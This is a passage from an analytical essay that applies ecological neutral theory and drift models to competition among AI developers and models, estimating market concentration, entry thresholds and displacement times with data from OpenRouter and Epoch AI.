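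For 20 organisations with yearly generations, the contest could easily be over in four years or still be going after thirty. It would therefore be hard to infer the number of independent choosers from one market's history. A lineage might disappear quickly because there were few choosers, because it was unlucky, or because the lineages weren't equal to begin with.

The standard deviation hardly depends on the number of starting lineages, because most of the uncertainty comes from the final pair. Even if every place starts with its own lineage, the standard deviation is only 0.54N.

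Long coexistence is also weak evidence that the competitors have reached a stable balance. Blythe and McKane show that once two neutral lineages have coexisted for long enough, every split between them is about equally likely, so 90 to 10 is about as likely as 50 to 50. Averaging T(x) over those splits gives an expected N/2 more generations of coexistence, and this figure stays the same however much longer the pair lasts.

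Newcomers' survival times vary even more. In a large community, a lineage with one place has a probability of about 1/(1 + t) of surviving for t generations, as long as it remains small. Half of all newcomers vanish within one generation and 90 percent within nine, but the rare ones that grow large last for hundreds of thousands of generations and raise the mean. Kessler and Shnerb find that the variance grows in proportion to N. With a million places, the mean is about 14 generations and the standard deviation about 1,800, so the mean is a poor guide to how long a given newcomer will last.

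### The decay of diversity

Counting lineages gives a competitor with one customer the same weight as one with half the market. Diversity, the chance that two random places hold different lineages, accounts for their shares. Two equal lineages have a diversity of about 0.5, while two with shares of 99% and 1% have a diversity of 0.02. Six equal lineages have a diversity of about 0.83.

Drift reduces expected diversity by the same fraction at every replacement. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs of places, and after a replacement exactly one of them consists of the newcomer and its parent. That pair cannot differ. Every other pair is, on average, as likely to differ as a random pair was before. Each replacement therefore removes 2/[N(N − 1)] of the expected diversity, which comes to about 2/N per generation:

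H(t) ≈ H₀ e^(−2t/N)

Here H₀ is the diversity at the start and t is in generations. The Wright–Fisher rate is half as large, 1/N per generation. In the earlier example of a growing market, this rate meant that diversity fell 5 percent a year with 20 independent choices. Baxter and colleagues confirm that the rate does not depend on the number of lineages, so six lineages lose diversity at the same proportional rate as two.

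Under Moran's rules, expected diversity halves every 0.35N generations, where N is the number of independent places. If a generation lasts one year, halving takes seven years for 20 places, about 350 years for a thousand and about 350,000 years for a million.

The smooth curve is an average over many possible histories, and no single market would follow it. In any one history, diversity rises as well as falls, and it reaches zero when the last rival disappears. Among pairs of neutral lineages that have coexisted for a long time, average diversity settles at about one third. After that, the overall average falls only because more pairs have lost one of their lineages. A market could look about as diverse as ever until shortly before its final loss.

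Experiments with AI agents have produced something close to this decay, though the agents were choosing words rather than models. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had copies of GPT-4o play a naming game. One agent names an object, and another hears the name and becomes somewhat more likely to use it. Then a new random pair plays. There is no right answer and no reward for agreeing. Groups of 24 agents with three possible names moved towards a single name, but the winning name differed from trial to trial.

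In Tanaka's mathematical model of the game, the chance that two names drawn from the group's average belief differ decays exponentially, as diversity does in the Moran process. The time to reach agreement grows as N² conversations, or N rounds in which each agent listens once on average. Agreement takes four times as long if a listener moves half as far towards each name it hears. If a listener hears several independent samples at once, the time grows in proportion to their number. Simulations and experiments with language models agreed with these scaling laws.

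A weak bias had more effect in larger groups. When eight GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents a weak bias made "Cat" win every time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports the same pattern in other models, including Llama and Qwen. Small groups could settle on either word within a few rounds, but above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word.

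## How new entrants offset random losses

In the calculations so far, no new lineages entered the market, so only one was left in the end. If new lineages keep arriving, the total number of lineages rises or falls until about as many arrive as vanish, and then fluctuates around that level.

### Hubbell's biodiversity number

The entry rate, ν, is the market's equivalent of the speciation rate. On average, Nν newcomers arrive per generation, each taking one place. Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Theory of time-averaged neutral dynamics with environmental stochasticity*, call this number θ, the "fundamental biodiversity number". A θ of 0.1 means an average of one newcomer every ten generations, and a θ of 5 means five per generation.

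Geneticists often define θ differently, for example as 4Nν in *An asymptotic sampling formula for the coalescent with Recombination* (2010). One factor of two reflects the slower drift of the Wright–Fisher process, and the other reflects animals' two sets of genes. A value of θ from genetics therefore can't be used directly in a Moran calculation.

θ determines diversity by setting the chance that two randomly chosen places hold the same lineage. If we trace their occupants back in time, there is a chance of 2/N in each generation that both copied the same source, and a chance of 2ν that one of them was a new entrant. The two places hold the same lineage if we reach the common source first, which has probability 1/(1 + θ). *Unifying Theories of Molecular, Community and Network Evolution* (2008) gives the same formula. The probability is 91 percent when θ is 0.1 and 17 percent when θ is 5.

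The same reasoning gives the number of lineages. With i places there are i(i − 1)/2 pairs that might share a source, so the next event in the trace is an entry with probability θ/(θ + i − 1). Each event leaves one fewer place to trace, and each entry accounts for exactly one lineage. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of lineages in the whole community:

S = Σ θ/(θ + i − 1), for i from 1 to N

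The first term is always 1, because there is always at least one lineage.

### Ewens's sampling formula

In 1972 the geneticist Warren Ewens found the probability of every possible way of dividing the places. Draw n places at random, and let a₁ be the number of lineages that hold exactly one of them, a₂ the number that hold exactly two, and so on. Then

P(a₁, …, aₙ) = n! / [θ(θ + 1)…(θ + n − 1)] × Π θ^(aⱼ) / (j^(aⱼ) aⱼ!)

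where Π means multiplying the terms for every j from 1 to n. Each lineage contributes a factor of θ, so a high θ favours divisions among many lineages. Each lineage also contributes a division by its size j, and the factorials count the arrangements that look alike. *Generalization of the Ewens sampling formula to arbitrary fitness landscapes* (2016) derives this as the special case in which no type has an advantage.

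For three customers drawn from a large market, the formula has three cases. All three use the same lineage with probability 2/[(θ + 1)(θ + 2)], exactly two do with probability 3θ/[(θ + 1)(θ + 2)], and all three use different lineages with probability θ²/[(θ + 1)(θ + 2)]. These probabilities are about 87, 13 and 0.4 percent when θ is 0.1, and about 5, 36 and 60 percent when θ is 5.

The table applies the theory to a whole market of 1,000 independent places. The values are calculated from Ewens's formula and its large-market limit.

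| θ | Lineages, on average | Lineages with at least a tenth of the places | Average share of the largest | Time with only one lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 94% | 48% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 27 | 3.0 | 30% | Practically none |

With a θ of 0.1, one lineage holds nearly the whole market, and small newcomers occasionally enter and then disappear. With a θ of 5, the market has 27 lineages, but only about three are sizeable.

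These figures apply to a market that has had time to settle. The gap between diversity and its long-run level shrinks at a rate of 2(1 + θ)/N per generation. With 1,000 places and a θ of 5, closing about two thirds of the gap takes 83 generations, which is about seven years if a generation lasts a month and 83 years if it lasts a year. The market for large language models has existed only since the early 2020s, so it may be far from equilibrium.

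### The entry threshold

Danino and colleagues give a simple test of whether a neutral community usually has more than one lineage. A newcomer lasts about ln N generations on average, so if newcomers arrive less often than that, each contest is usually over before the next one starts, and the community spends most of its time with a single lineage. More than one lineage is therefore typical only if

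νN ln N > 1

or, equivalently, if θ exceeds 1/ln N. This threshold barely depends on the size of the market. It takes one newcomer every three generations with 20 places, every seven with a thousand and every fourteen with a million.

Just past the threshold, one lineage usually still holds most of the places. With 1,000 places and θ exactly at the threshold, Ewens's formula gives a single lineage about 34 percent of the time, and two places chosen at random hold different lineages only 13 percent of the time. Most of the other lineages are tiny. Several lineages of comparable size require a θ of around 1 or more.

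The broader AI market seems to be well above the threshold. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The number of organisations whose models had appeared there grew from 43 to 85 between January and early December 2025, almost four a month. If each newcomer started with one independent place and a generation lasted a month, θ would be about 4, and the leader of a settled neutral market would hold about 35 percent of it on average. With a generation of a year, θ would be about 46 and the leader's average share about 7 percent.

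Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at 50 percent that year, and Google's peaked at just above 40 percent. These peaks look closer to the monthly figure, but they could also mean that the market had not settled or that the competitors were not equal. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, since many are startups and programming accounts for about half of recent usage.

### Why most lineages are rare

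The balance between arrivals and losses produces the long tail of small lineages. Each generation θ newcomers arrive with one place each, so in equilibrium about θ lineages must lose their only place per generation. Each place comes up for replacement about once a generation, so there must be about θ lineages with one place. These lineages also grow to two places at a rate of about θ per generation, and an equal number must shrink back from two to one. A lineage with two places loses one twice as often as a lineage with one, so there are about θ/2 lineages with two places. By the same argument, there are about θ/3 lineages with three places and θ/j with j places.

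According to Danino and Shnerb, the number of larger lineages with a share near x is proportional to (1 − x)^θ / [x(1 − x)]. This is Fisher's log-series, which *Understanding Species Abundance Distributions in Complex Ecosystems of Interacting Species* (2021) describes as typical of large neutral communities with many species. In the market with 1,000 places and a θ of 5, about 14 of the 27 lineages hold 1 percent of the places or less, while the top three hold about 30, 17 and 12 percent on average. Since no lineage in this market is better than any other, the leaders are the few newcomers that had a long run of luck. A skewed market therefore does not by itself show that the leader is better.

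A good fit to the log-series also does not show that the competitors are equal. For example, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), credits 20 organisations with 90 notable models in 2025. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and five organisations had one each. A θ of about 7.7 gives 20 lineages among 90 places. With that θ, the largest lineage should hold about 23 percent of the places on average, and OpenAI's share was 21 percent.

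Yet a Hong Kong university with one release probably did not have the same chances as OpenAI. *How likely is speciation in neutral ecology?* (2011) notes that neutral theory is flexible enough to fit nearly any distribution of abundances. Telling luck from quality therefore requires other evidence, such as how shares change over time.

### Entrants that start with a large share

New species in Hubbell's basic model start with one individual, but a new AI model can gain a large share of usage within months. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models reached 20 percent of usage in mid-2025, and xAI took substantial share from Google and Anthropic after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in August. Both companies had released models before, so these were not strictly new lineages, but a well-funded newcomer might do the same.

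A free open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can spread particularly quickly because its developer doesn't need the chips to run it. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that were each offered by at least ten hosting companies.

A newcomer that starts with a large share tends to survive random losses for much longer. In a market of 1,000 places with no further entry, a newcomer with one place lasts about 7.5 generations on average before it either disappears or takes the whole market, while one with 20 percent of the places lasts about 500. One arrival of that larger size every few hundred generations would therefore be enough to keep any monopoly from lasting long.

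Suppose that large entrants arrive r times per generation and each takes a share p of the places at random. After an arrival, two random places hold the same lineage if both went to the entrant, or if neither did and they already matched. Balancing this against drift gives the long-run chance of a match:

F = (2/N + rp²) / [2/N + r(2p − p²)]

With 1,000 places, monthly generations and one 20 percent entrant a year, F is 1/6. A θ of 5, which would require sixty one-place entrants a year, gives the same diversity. But each large entrant takes, on average, a fifth of every existing lineage's places. A lineage that held half the market would be down to about 26 percent after three such arrivals, so entrants would be a bigger threat to incumbents in this market than drift.

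Hubbell also considered speciation in which a species splits at random into two. *How likely is speciation in neutral ecology?* calls this more realistic than starting from one individual, although the resulting abundance curves fit the data less well. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company splitting up, with each part keeping some of the customers. Unlike an ordinary large entrant, the new company would take customers from only one incumbent.

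All of this assumes that the entrant has no lasting advantage. That may be true if it won customers through launch publicity or a temporary discount. It is less likely for open models as a group, which Demirer and colleagues found to be about 90 percent cheaper than closed models of similar measured intelligence.

### When the cost of training closes entry

If training becomes too expensive for newcomers, ν falls to zero and the number of lineages can only go down. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the cost of the most expensive known training run over time. By July 2026 that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. It had therefore only about doubled each year, perhaps because cost estimates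 exist for only some models.

Competing at the frontier costs far more than one training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. A newcomer could rent computing instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but this would still be very expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

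That analysis identifies five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. On OpenRouter, the number of developers of closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while developers of open models kept arriving. Eight months is too short to show that developers of closed models have stopped entering. If one arrived per year on average, about half of all eight-month periods would have no new entrant.

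Even if entry closed, losses could be slow. If five lineages started out equal and generations were yearly, the first lineage would disappear after about two years on average with 20 independent places, but after about 117 years with 1,000.

If entry closed, a market with many small lineages would lose them quickly at first. In the market with 1,000 places, monthly generations and a θ of 5, the number of lineages would fall from 27 to about 14 within a year and to about five within ten years. But diversity would fall only 2 percent in the first year and 21 percent over ten years, because most of the lost lineages would have been tiny. Counting surviving developers would therefore overstate how fast the market was becoming concentrated.

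New developers could also become unable to compete at the frontier but still be able to enter just behind it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that when usage was ranked by model intelligence, even the model at the 90th percentile was well below the most capable one available. Newcomers could win those customers without matching the largest training budgets.

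It is less clear whether newcomers could then earn enough to reach the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI computing power is still outside the top developers, but that these developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave newcomers less to rent.

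## How small an advantage overrides chance, and how slowly it displaces a rival

So far, each place in the market has had the same prospects whichever lineage held it. But Hardin's axiom of inequality holds that no two real competitors are ever exactly equal. In a large market, the theory breaks down with almost any lasting difference, because even a tiny advantage is enough to determine which lineage wins, although displacing the rival takes a very long time.

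### The better lineage's chance of winning

Suppose lineage A has a lasting advantage, s, over its only rival, B. Whenever a place falls vacant, each place held by A is 1 + s times as likely as each place held by B to supply the next occupant. If s is 1 percent and the two have equal shares, A fills 50.25 percent of vacancies on average, compared with 49.75 percent for B.

A's expected number of places now rises over time, so its chance of winning is no longer equal to its share. A similar argument still works, though. At every split, A is 1 + s times as likely to gain a place as to lose one. It follows that the average of (1 + s)^−n stays constant, where n is A's current number of places. This quantity ends at (1 + s)^−N if A takes all N places, and at 1 if A disappears. If A wins with probability Π, then

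(1 + s)^−n = Π (1 + s)^−N + (1 − Π)

which gives

Π = [1 − (1 + s)^−n] / [1 − (1 + s)^−N]

The formula is exact if the departing occupant can also be the parent, and very close otherwise unless N is tiny.

When the two models start with equal shares, A's odds of winning are (1 + s)^(N/2) to 1, or about e^(Ns/2) to 1, so they depend mainly on the product Ns. If Ns is far below 1, A's chance of winning is close to 50 percent. It rises to 62 percent when Ns is 1, 95 percent when Ns is 6 and 99.3 percent when Ns is 10. The table gives A's chance of winning from equal shares.

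| Independent places (N) | s = 0.001% | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 62% | 99.3% | Practically certain |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | Practically certain | Practically certain | Practically certain |

With a million independent places, an advantage of six parts in a million gives A a 95 percent chance of displacing its rival. (Under the Wright–Fisher convention, drift is half as strong, so half that advantage is enough.) Nobody could measure such a small difference directly. Even an advantage of 1 percent would take about 160,000 observed choices to detect with reasonable confidence, because the better lineage is chosen only 50.25 percent of the time.

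In the GPT-4o naming games, likewise, a weak bias reliably decided the outcome only in large groups. In ecology, Orrock and Fletcher (2005) argue that anything that changes the total number of competitors in a habitat, such as fragmentation or predation, can change which species wins, and may even let an inferior invader replace a superior resident. The equivalent for AI models would be a change in who chooses. If a million independent users handed their choice to 20 organisations, a lineage 1 percent worse than its equally large rival would see its chance of displacing that rival rise from practically zero to 48 percent. However, the organisations might also compare models more carefully than the users did, which would raise s.

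A better lineage that starts small is still likely to die out by chance. In a large market, a newcomer with one place and an advantage of s wins with probability s/(1 + s), which is about 1 percent if s is 1 percent and 9 percent if s is 10 percent. With no advantage, its chance in a market of a million places would be one in a million. A lineage with a 1 percent advantage needs about 70 places for an even chance of winning and about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Entrants that gain a large share at launch therefore avoid most of this risk. In a market of 1,000 places, an entrant with a 1 percent advantage that starts with 20 percent of the places wins 86 percent of the time.

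### How long it takes

Once an advantage is large enough to dominate chance, the ratio of A's share to B's grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, as in Hardin's bank. For A to go from 10 percent of the places to 90 percent, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9. That 81-fold increase takes (ln 81)/s, or about 4.4/s, generations. The size of the market doesn't affect this time, although it does determine whether the advantage dominates chance.

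| Advantage (s) | Independent places needed for a 99% chance of winning from equal shares | Generations from 10% to 90% | With monthly choices | With yearly choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 43,900 | 3,700 years | 44,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 4,390 | 370 years | 4,400 years |
| 1% | 920 | 439 | 37 years | 440 years |
| 10% | 96 | 44 | 3.7 years | 44 years |

An advantage can make the winner nearly certain and still have no visible effect for thousands of years. With an advantage of six parts in a million, a model's share would take about 730,000 generations to grow from 10 to 90 percent, or 61,000 years if users choose a model once a month.

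These times leave out chance, which matters most when one lineage has few places. Danino and colleagues include it by adding one term to the equation for T, the expected number of generations until one of two lineages is gone:

T″(x) + sN T′(x) = −N / [x(1 − x)]

A numerical solution for equal starting shares shows that a growing advantage raises the better lineage's chance of winning well before it shortens the contest much. When Ns is 1, that chance has risen from 50 to 62 percent, but the expected time has only fallen from 0.69N to 0.68N generations. When Ns is 10, the better lineage almost always wins, but the contest still takes 0.32N generations, nearly half as long as between equals.

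For larger values of Ns, the time from equal shares is close to [ln(Ns) + 0.58]/s. Danino and colleagues calculate that the longest expected time from any starting point is roughly 2 ln(Ns)/s. This is about twice as long because the better lineage starts out rare and has to grow before it can displace its rival.

With a million places and an advantage of 1 percent, two lineages that start with equal shares coexist for about 980 generations, or 82 years with monthly choices. But the loser falls below 10 percent of the places after about 220 generations and below 1 percent after about 460, so it barely matters for more than half of that time. The time the winner takes to go from 10 to 90 percent is probably more useful for studying the balance of power than the total time of coexistence.

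If there are more than two lineages, the gap between the best two determines how long the competition lasts. Suppose four start with equal shares, and the other three are 1, 2 and 5 percent worse than the leader. After 100 generations, the leader has about 66 percent of the places and the others have 24, 9 and 0.4 percent, so the second best still has almost all of its original share.

### Slow displacement explains more than neutrality

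Going by the calculations, near-equal lineages that coexist for a long time are probably not neutral in most cases. Drift takes a long time to eliminate sizeable lineages only if there are many independent places, and with that many places even a minute advantage overrides drift.

Suppose that one lineage's advantage over another is equally likely to have any value between −1 and +1 percent, and that a pair counts as effectively neutral if Ns, the number of independent places times the size of the advantage, is below 1. With a million places, only one pair in 10,000 would qualify. With 1,000 places, one in ten would. With 20 places, every pair would qualify, but drift would still eliminate one of the two lineages after about 14 generations on average.

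Long coexistence much more commonly results from a small advantage s combined with long generations. If customers choose monthly, the better lineage takes more than ten years to go from a 10 to a 90 percent share only if its advantage is below about 3.7 percent. If they choose yearly, it takes that long even with an advantage of up to 44 percent. If only a tenth of customers seriously reconsider each year, so that a generation lasts ten years, a 10 percent advantage takes over 400 years. These figures assume that the same lineage remains the better one throughout.

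### Simulated forests with unequal trees

Ecologists reached a similar conclusion using simulations that relaxed Hubbell's assumption that species are equal. *Neutral theory in community ecology* (Zhou and Zhang, 2008) reviews two early attempts, by Zhang and Lin in 1997 and by Yu, Terborgh and Potts in 1998. Both found that when species differed slightly in birth or death rate, they coexisted for a much shorter time, and the species with the higher birth rate or lower death rate soon dominated.

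Fuentes (2004), in *Slight differences among individuals and the unified neutral theory of biodiversity*, gave individual organisms small heritable differences in their ability to survive. A single species of relatively fit organisms became overwhelmingly dominant when offspring could spread widely through a large community, but the whole community soon died out when offspring stayed close to their parents. Fuentes concluded that neutral theory is not robust to slight departures from its most controversial assumption.

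Zhou and Zhang (2008), in *A nearly neutral model of biodiversity*, found that slight differences in fecundity made the time to extinction much shorter than strict neutrality predicts, even in large communities where offspring didn't spread far. Communities also had far fewer species, and the fitter ones tended to be more common. Although these differences worked against coexistence, species could still live together for a considerable time.

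How "dramatic" the effect is depends on the comparison. In a market with a million places and monthly choices, two equal lineages would coexist for about 58,000 years on average. A 1 percent advantage for one of them cuts this by a factor of about 700, to 82 years, which is still longer than most people plan for. The simulations show that neutral theory gives badly wrong times for nearly equal species, but not that such species vanish quickly.

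### Hubbell's reply about limited dispersal

Hubbell replied that real species seldom compete directly. Seeds don't reach every gap in a forest, so a weaker species can take a gap because no seed of a stronger one is there. Hurtt and Pacala called this winning by forfeit in 1995. Hubbell argued that if it happens often enough, it could postpone exclusion indefinitely and make unequal species behave as if they were neutral.

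In 2006 he went further, using a spatial model to argue that species in rich communities can easily evolve towards equivalence. According to Zhou and Zhang's review, he pointed out that on Barro Colorado Island, two trees of the same species have on average only four species in common among their 20 nearest neighbours. A species that faces different rivals everywhere is under no consistent pressure to become different from any of them.

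Peng, Zhou and Zhang (2012) tested the reply about forfeits in *Dispersal and recruitment limitation contribute differently to community assembly* by simulating a forest of 128 by 128 cells, each with room for one adult tree. They set the standard deviation of competitive strength among species at 0, 0.5, 1 or 5 percent. In each round, an average of 5 percent of the trees died, and seeds competed for the gaps. The simulations also varied how far seeds travelled and whether each tree produced 100, 10 or 1 per round.

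When species did not differ in strength, diversity declined very slowly over 10,000 rounds. Even the smallest differences made it fall quickly when seeds were plentiful and travelled far, and moderate limits on seed number and distance had almost no effect. A shortage as severe as one seed per tree could offset the smallest differences by itself, but even extreme limits on distance could not. The rapid decline with small differences fits the Ns threshold, since 16,384 places and a difference of 0.5 percent give an Ns of about 80. Peng and colleagues also note that Hurtt and Pacala's model gave each species its own niche. When other researchers removed the niches, seed shortage could no longer make up for the differences in strength.

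Under extreme limits, the forest had the pattern of common and rare species that neutral theory predicts, but the stronger common species were still more abundant than the weaker ones. In runs where stronger species dominated, the remaining species behaved almost neutrally. This is probably because, as with newcomers, a small difference in strength has little effect on a lineage with only a few places.

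Forfeits could occur in a market for AI models when a buyer's cloud provider offers only one of two rival models, or when the buyer has never heard of the other. If a fraction f of buyers consider only one model, and each model gets these buyers in proportion to its current share, the effective advantage falls from s to (1 − f)s. If half of buyers consider only one model, displacement takes twice as long. If nine tenths do, an advantage of 10 percent acts like one of 1 percent, and going from 10 to 90 percent of the market takes 37 years instead of 3.7 if buyers choose monthly. As in the simulated forest, forfeits must be extremely common to slow displacement much.

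The calculation changes if the weaker lineage has a fixed group of buyers that its rival cannot reach, such as a government that buys only from domestic developers. The weaker lineage would keep those buyers however inferior its model was, which is closer to having its own niche than to neutrality.

### Higher births paid for by higher deaths

Another reply is that species can look very different and still be equal overall, because a high birth rate often comes with a high death rate. Lin, Zhang and He (2009), in *Demographic trade-offs in a neutral model explain death-rate–abundance-rank relationship*, simulated two such species in a community of 500 individuals. They varied the two death rates but kept the ratio of births to deaths the same for both species, and ran each combination 1,000 times. One species started with 50, 90 or 99 percent of the community.

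A species' chance of taking over always equalled its starting share, just as it does when the species are identical. But the time to takeover varied more than tenfold. When two species started with equal shares, they coexisted longer the more their death rates differed, even when Lin and colleagues counted time in deaths rather than years. When one species started rare, the two coexisted longer if the rare species lived longer and reproduced less.

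Lin and colleagues then simulated 200,000 individuals, with new species arriving at a steady rate. Species with low death rates accumulated because they were better at surviving while they had few members. Species with high death rates also had high birth rates, so the ones that survived this early period were more likely to become very common.

An AI lineage with long contracts and slow growth could be the equal of one that gains and loses customers quickly. Suppose A loses 2 percent of its customers a month and B loses 10 percent. They would be equal if B were five times as likely as A, per existing customer, to attract the next one. By analogy with the simulations, the two would probably coexist longest if the smaller lineage had the more loyal customers.

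The balance has to be exact, though. If B were only 4.95 times as likely to attract the next customer, A would be about 1 percent fitter, which in a large market would be enough for A to win. *Different but equal* makes the same point about species, which have equal fitness only under one special form of the trade-off. Measurements don't suggest that trees meet this condition. According to Zhou and Zhang's review, the ratio of births to deaths for 63 tree species in the early 1990s ranged from 0.20 to 4.36. A few years of data can't show that these differences last, but they are far larger than the fractions of a percent that matter in a large community.

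Lin and colleagues distinguish equalizing effects, which make competitors' fitness more similar, from stabilizing effects, which help a species recover when it becomes rare. Trade-offs between births and deaths are equalizing, so they may lengthen coexistence but do not help a declining species recover.

### Clusters of near-equal species

Competition itself may also produce groups of near-equals. In 2006 Marten Scheffer and Egbert van Nes simulated species placed along a line by a trait such as body size, with more similar species competing more strongly. The species gathered into evenly spaced clusters, with many similar species in each and few in between, whereas ecologists had expected only well-separated species to survive. This clustering became known as emergent neutrality.

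A species between two clusters competes with both and soon disappears, but exclusion is slow inside a cluster, where a species competes mostly with others that are almost as good as it is. The clusters are far enough apart to coexist as separate niches, while the species within each come close to neutral drift. The idea combines niche theory and neutral theory without needing an exact balance.

Scheffer, Vergnon and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of Functionally Redundant Species; Evidence from Beetles*, looked for this pattern among the world's 4,168 species of diving beetle. Size largely determines what these beetles can eat. In every region, sizes clustered around several regularly spaced values. The researchers also compared 28,762 pairs of species that lived together in Dutch ditches. Most pairs were either very similar in length or differed by a factor of at least 1.35, and differences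 of 10 to 20 percent were uncommon.

The same study also covers Australian diving beetles, some of which were forced into underground aquifers by a drying climate about five million years ago. The community in each aquifer then evolved in isolation. Most of the 34 aquifers studied contained just one small, one medium and one large species. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that there was too little food for more than one species per niche. Competitive exclusion would also produce this pattern if it had enough time and no newcomers arrived.

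In *Generalizing clusters of similar species as a signature of coexistence under competition*, D'Andrea, Riolo and Ostling (2019) simulated how long clusters persist. They added random births, deaths and immigration to several models of competition, most with 21,000 individuals and about 400 species in the surrounding region. With the standard competition equations, more than 80 percent of runs had significant clusters, compared with 7 or 8 percent of neutral runs. Too much immigration blurred the pattern, but when immigration stopped, species disappeared and each cluster thinned out towards a single species. Clusters of near-equals are therefore temporary unless something keeps replenishing them.

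D'Andrea and colleagues found several clusters when species divided up resources or habitats, and also when weaker competitors compensated by producing more seeds. If the same trait is best everywhere and has no offsetting disadvantage, as when plants compete for light and taller is always better, species tend to form a single cluster around it.

### What would keep AI models nearly equal

Emergent neutrality is an untested analogy for AI models. A niche might be a type of work at a certain price, such as simple tasks in bulk or long programming jobs where quality matters most. Models aimed at one niche would compete mainly with each other, while a model too expensive for the bulk tasks and too weak for the programming jobs would lose to both groups. But if customers always preferred the most capable model, plants competing for light would be a better comparison, and one cluster would form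 at the frontier.

Within a cluster, developers could stay close because they copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff, train on much of the same public text and buy the same chips. Distilling a rival's model has a similar effect. All of these shrink s, and they do so much faster than evolution, which may need many generations to make two species similar.

When a rival copies the leader after a constant delay, copying slows the rival's displacement but doesn't prevent it. As a rough calculation, suppose each month of progress makes a model 0.5 percent more attractive to customers who choose monthly. If the rival is six months behind, the leader keeps a 3 percent advantage and takes about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market. If the rival is two months behind, the advantage is 1 percent and the same change takes about 37 years. Copying makes the lineages more equal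 but doesn't stabilize their coexistence, because a lineage gains no advantage from becoming rare.

Other forces widen the gaps between lineages. A developer with more customers earns more money to spend on computing and may collect more data from use, both of which can improve its next model. It may also keep its methods secret, or use its best models to speed up its own research before rivals have anything as good. In each case, an early lead makes a later lead more likely. Neutral models of biological species don't include this effect, since a common species' offspring are no fitter than a rare one's.

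Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent advantage in a large market where users choose monthly. If the advantage stays constant, the model takes 37 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market. If the advantage doubles every year, it takes less than five. If copying halves the advantage every year, a model that starts with 50 percent of the market never gets much beyond 54 percent. Whether a lead grows or fades could therefore matter more than its initial size when models are nearly equal.

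## What happens when the lead keeps changing hands

The calculations so far assumed either that one lineage had a lasting advantage or that none had any advantage. Frontier AI may fit neither case, because each major release can put its developer ahead until a rival releases something better. Two lineages could then be equal on average over many years, even though one is clearly ahead in any given month.

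Ecologists call this time-averaged neutrality. As *Asymmetric Variability* (2025) explains, all species have the same fitness in the long run, but not at every moment. One species of tree might do well in wet years and another in dry years.

Kessler, Suweis and colleagues (2015) point out in *Neutral dynamics with environmental noise* that good and bad years can balance in two ways. In the first, the average change is zero. For example, a bad year halves a population and a good year adds 50 percent, but one year of each leaves the population at 75 percent of its original size. In the second, a good year doubles the population, which undoes the halving. When two lineages compete for the same places, equality on average is best taken in the second sense, so the ratio between their shares is as likely to double as to halve.

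### Changes that hit every place at once

Drift comes from separate accidents, most of which cancel out. If two lineages hold a million places each, drift typically moves about 1,000 places from one to the other in a generation. A rival's new release, however, affects all of a lineage's places at once. If it makes the lineage 10 percent less attractive, the lineage loses nearly 50,000 places in a generation. In a market twice the size, this loss would double, while the typical change from drift would grow by only about 40 percent. Danino and Shnerb describe this using variance, which grows in proportion to a population's size under drift, but with the square of its size when conditions fluctuate.

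Fluctuations therefore outweigh drift easily in large markets. With equal shares and a million independent places, fluctuations outweigh drift once the ratio between the shares typically changes by more than about 0.3 percent per generation. The threshold rises to about 9 percent with a thousand places. With only 20, the ratio would have to nearly double or halve in a typical generation.

### The random walk

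The simplest way to follow such a contest is to track the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. This log ratio is 0 when the shares are equal, 1 when the first lineage has 73 percent of the market, and −1 when the second does. A given advantage changes the log ratio by the same amount in each generation, whatever the current shares. If chance decides which lineage has the advantage in each period, the log ratio follows a random walk, moving up or down at random.

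Suppose the variance of its yearly change is V. The square of a random walk's distance from its starting point then grows by V per year on average. If the contest starts from equal shares and ends when the log ratio reaches either L or −L, the square at the end is L², so the expected time is

T = L² / V

In a community of N places, the smaller lineage has about one place left when the ratio is 1 in N. L is then ln N, so the persistence time is about (ln N)² / V. *Species coexistence in a neutral dynamics with environmental noise* (Hidalgo, Suweis and Maritan, 2016) derives this result for two species whose fortunes switch at random, and its simulations show the same dependence on N in large communities.

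Suppose the yearly change in the log ratio has a standard deviation of 1. From equal shares, it takes about 21 years on average for one lineage to fall to a hundredth of the other's size, because (ln 100)² is 21.2. Falling to a ten-thousandth takes about 85 years, four times as long, because ln 10,000 is twice ln 100. These figures assume that the log ratio moves gradually. If it moved up or down by exactly 1 once a year, the times would be 25 and 100 years.

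The table shows how the times change with the size of the swing. Halving the swing makes them four times as long.

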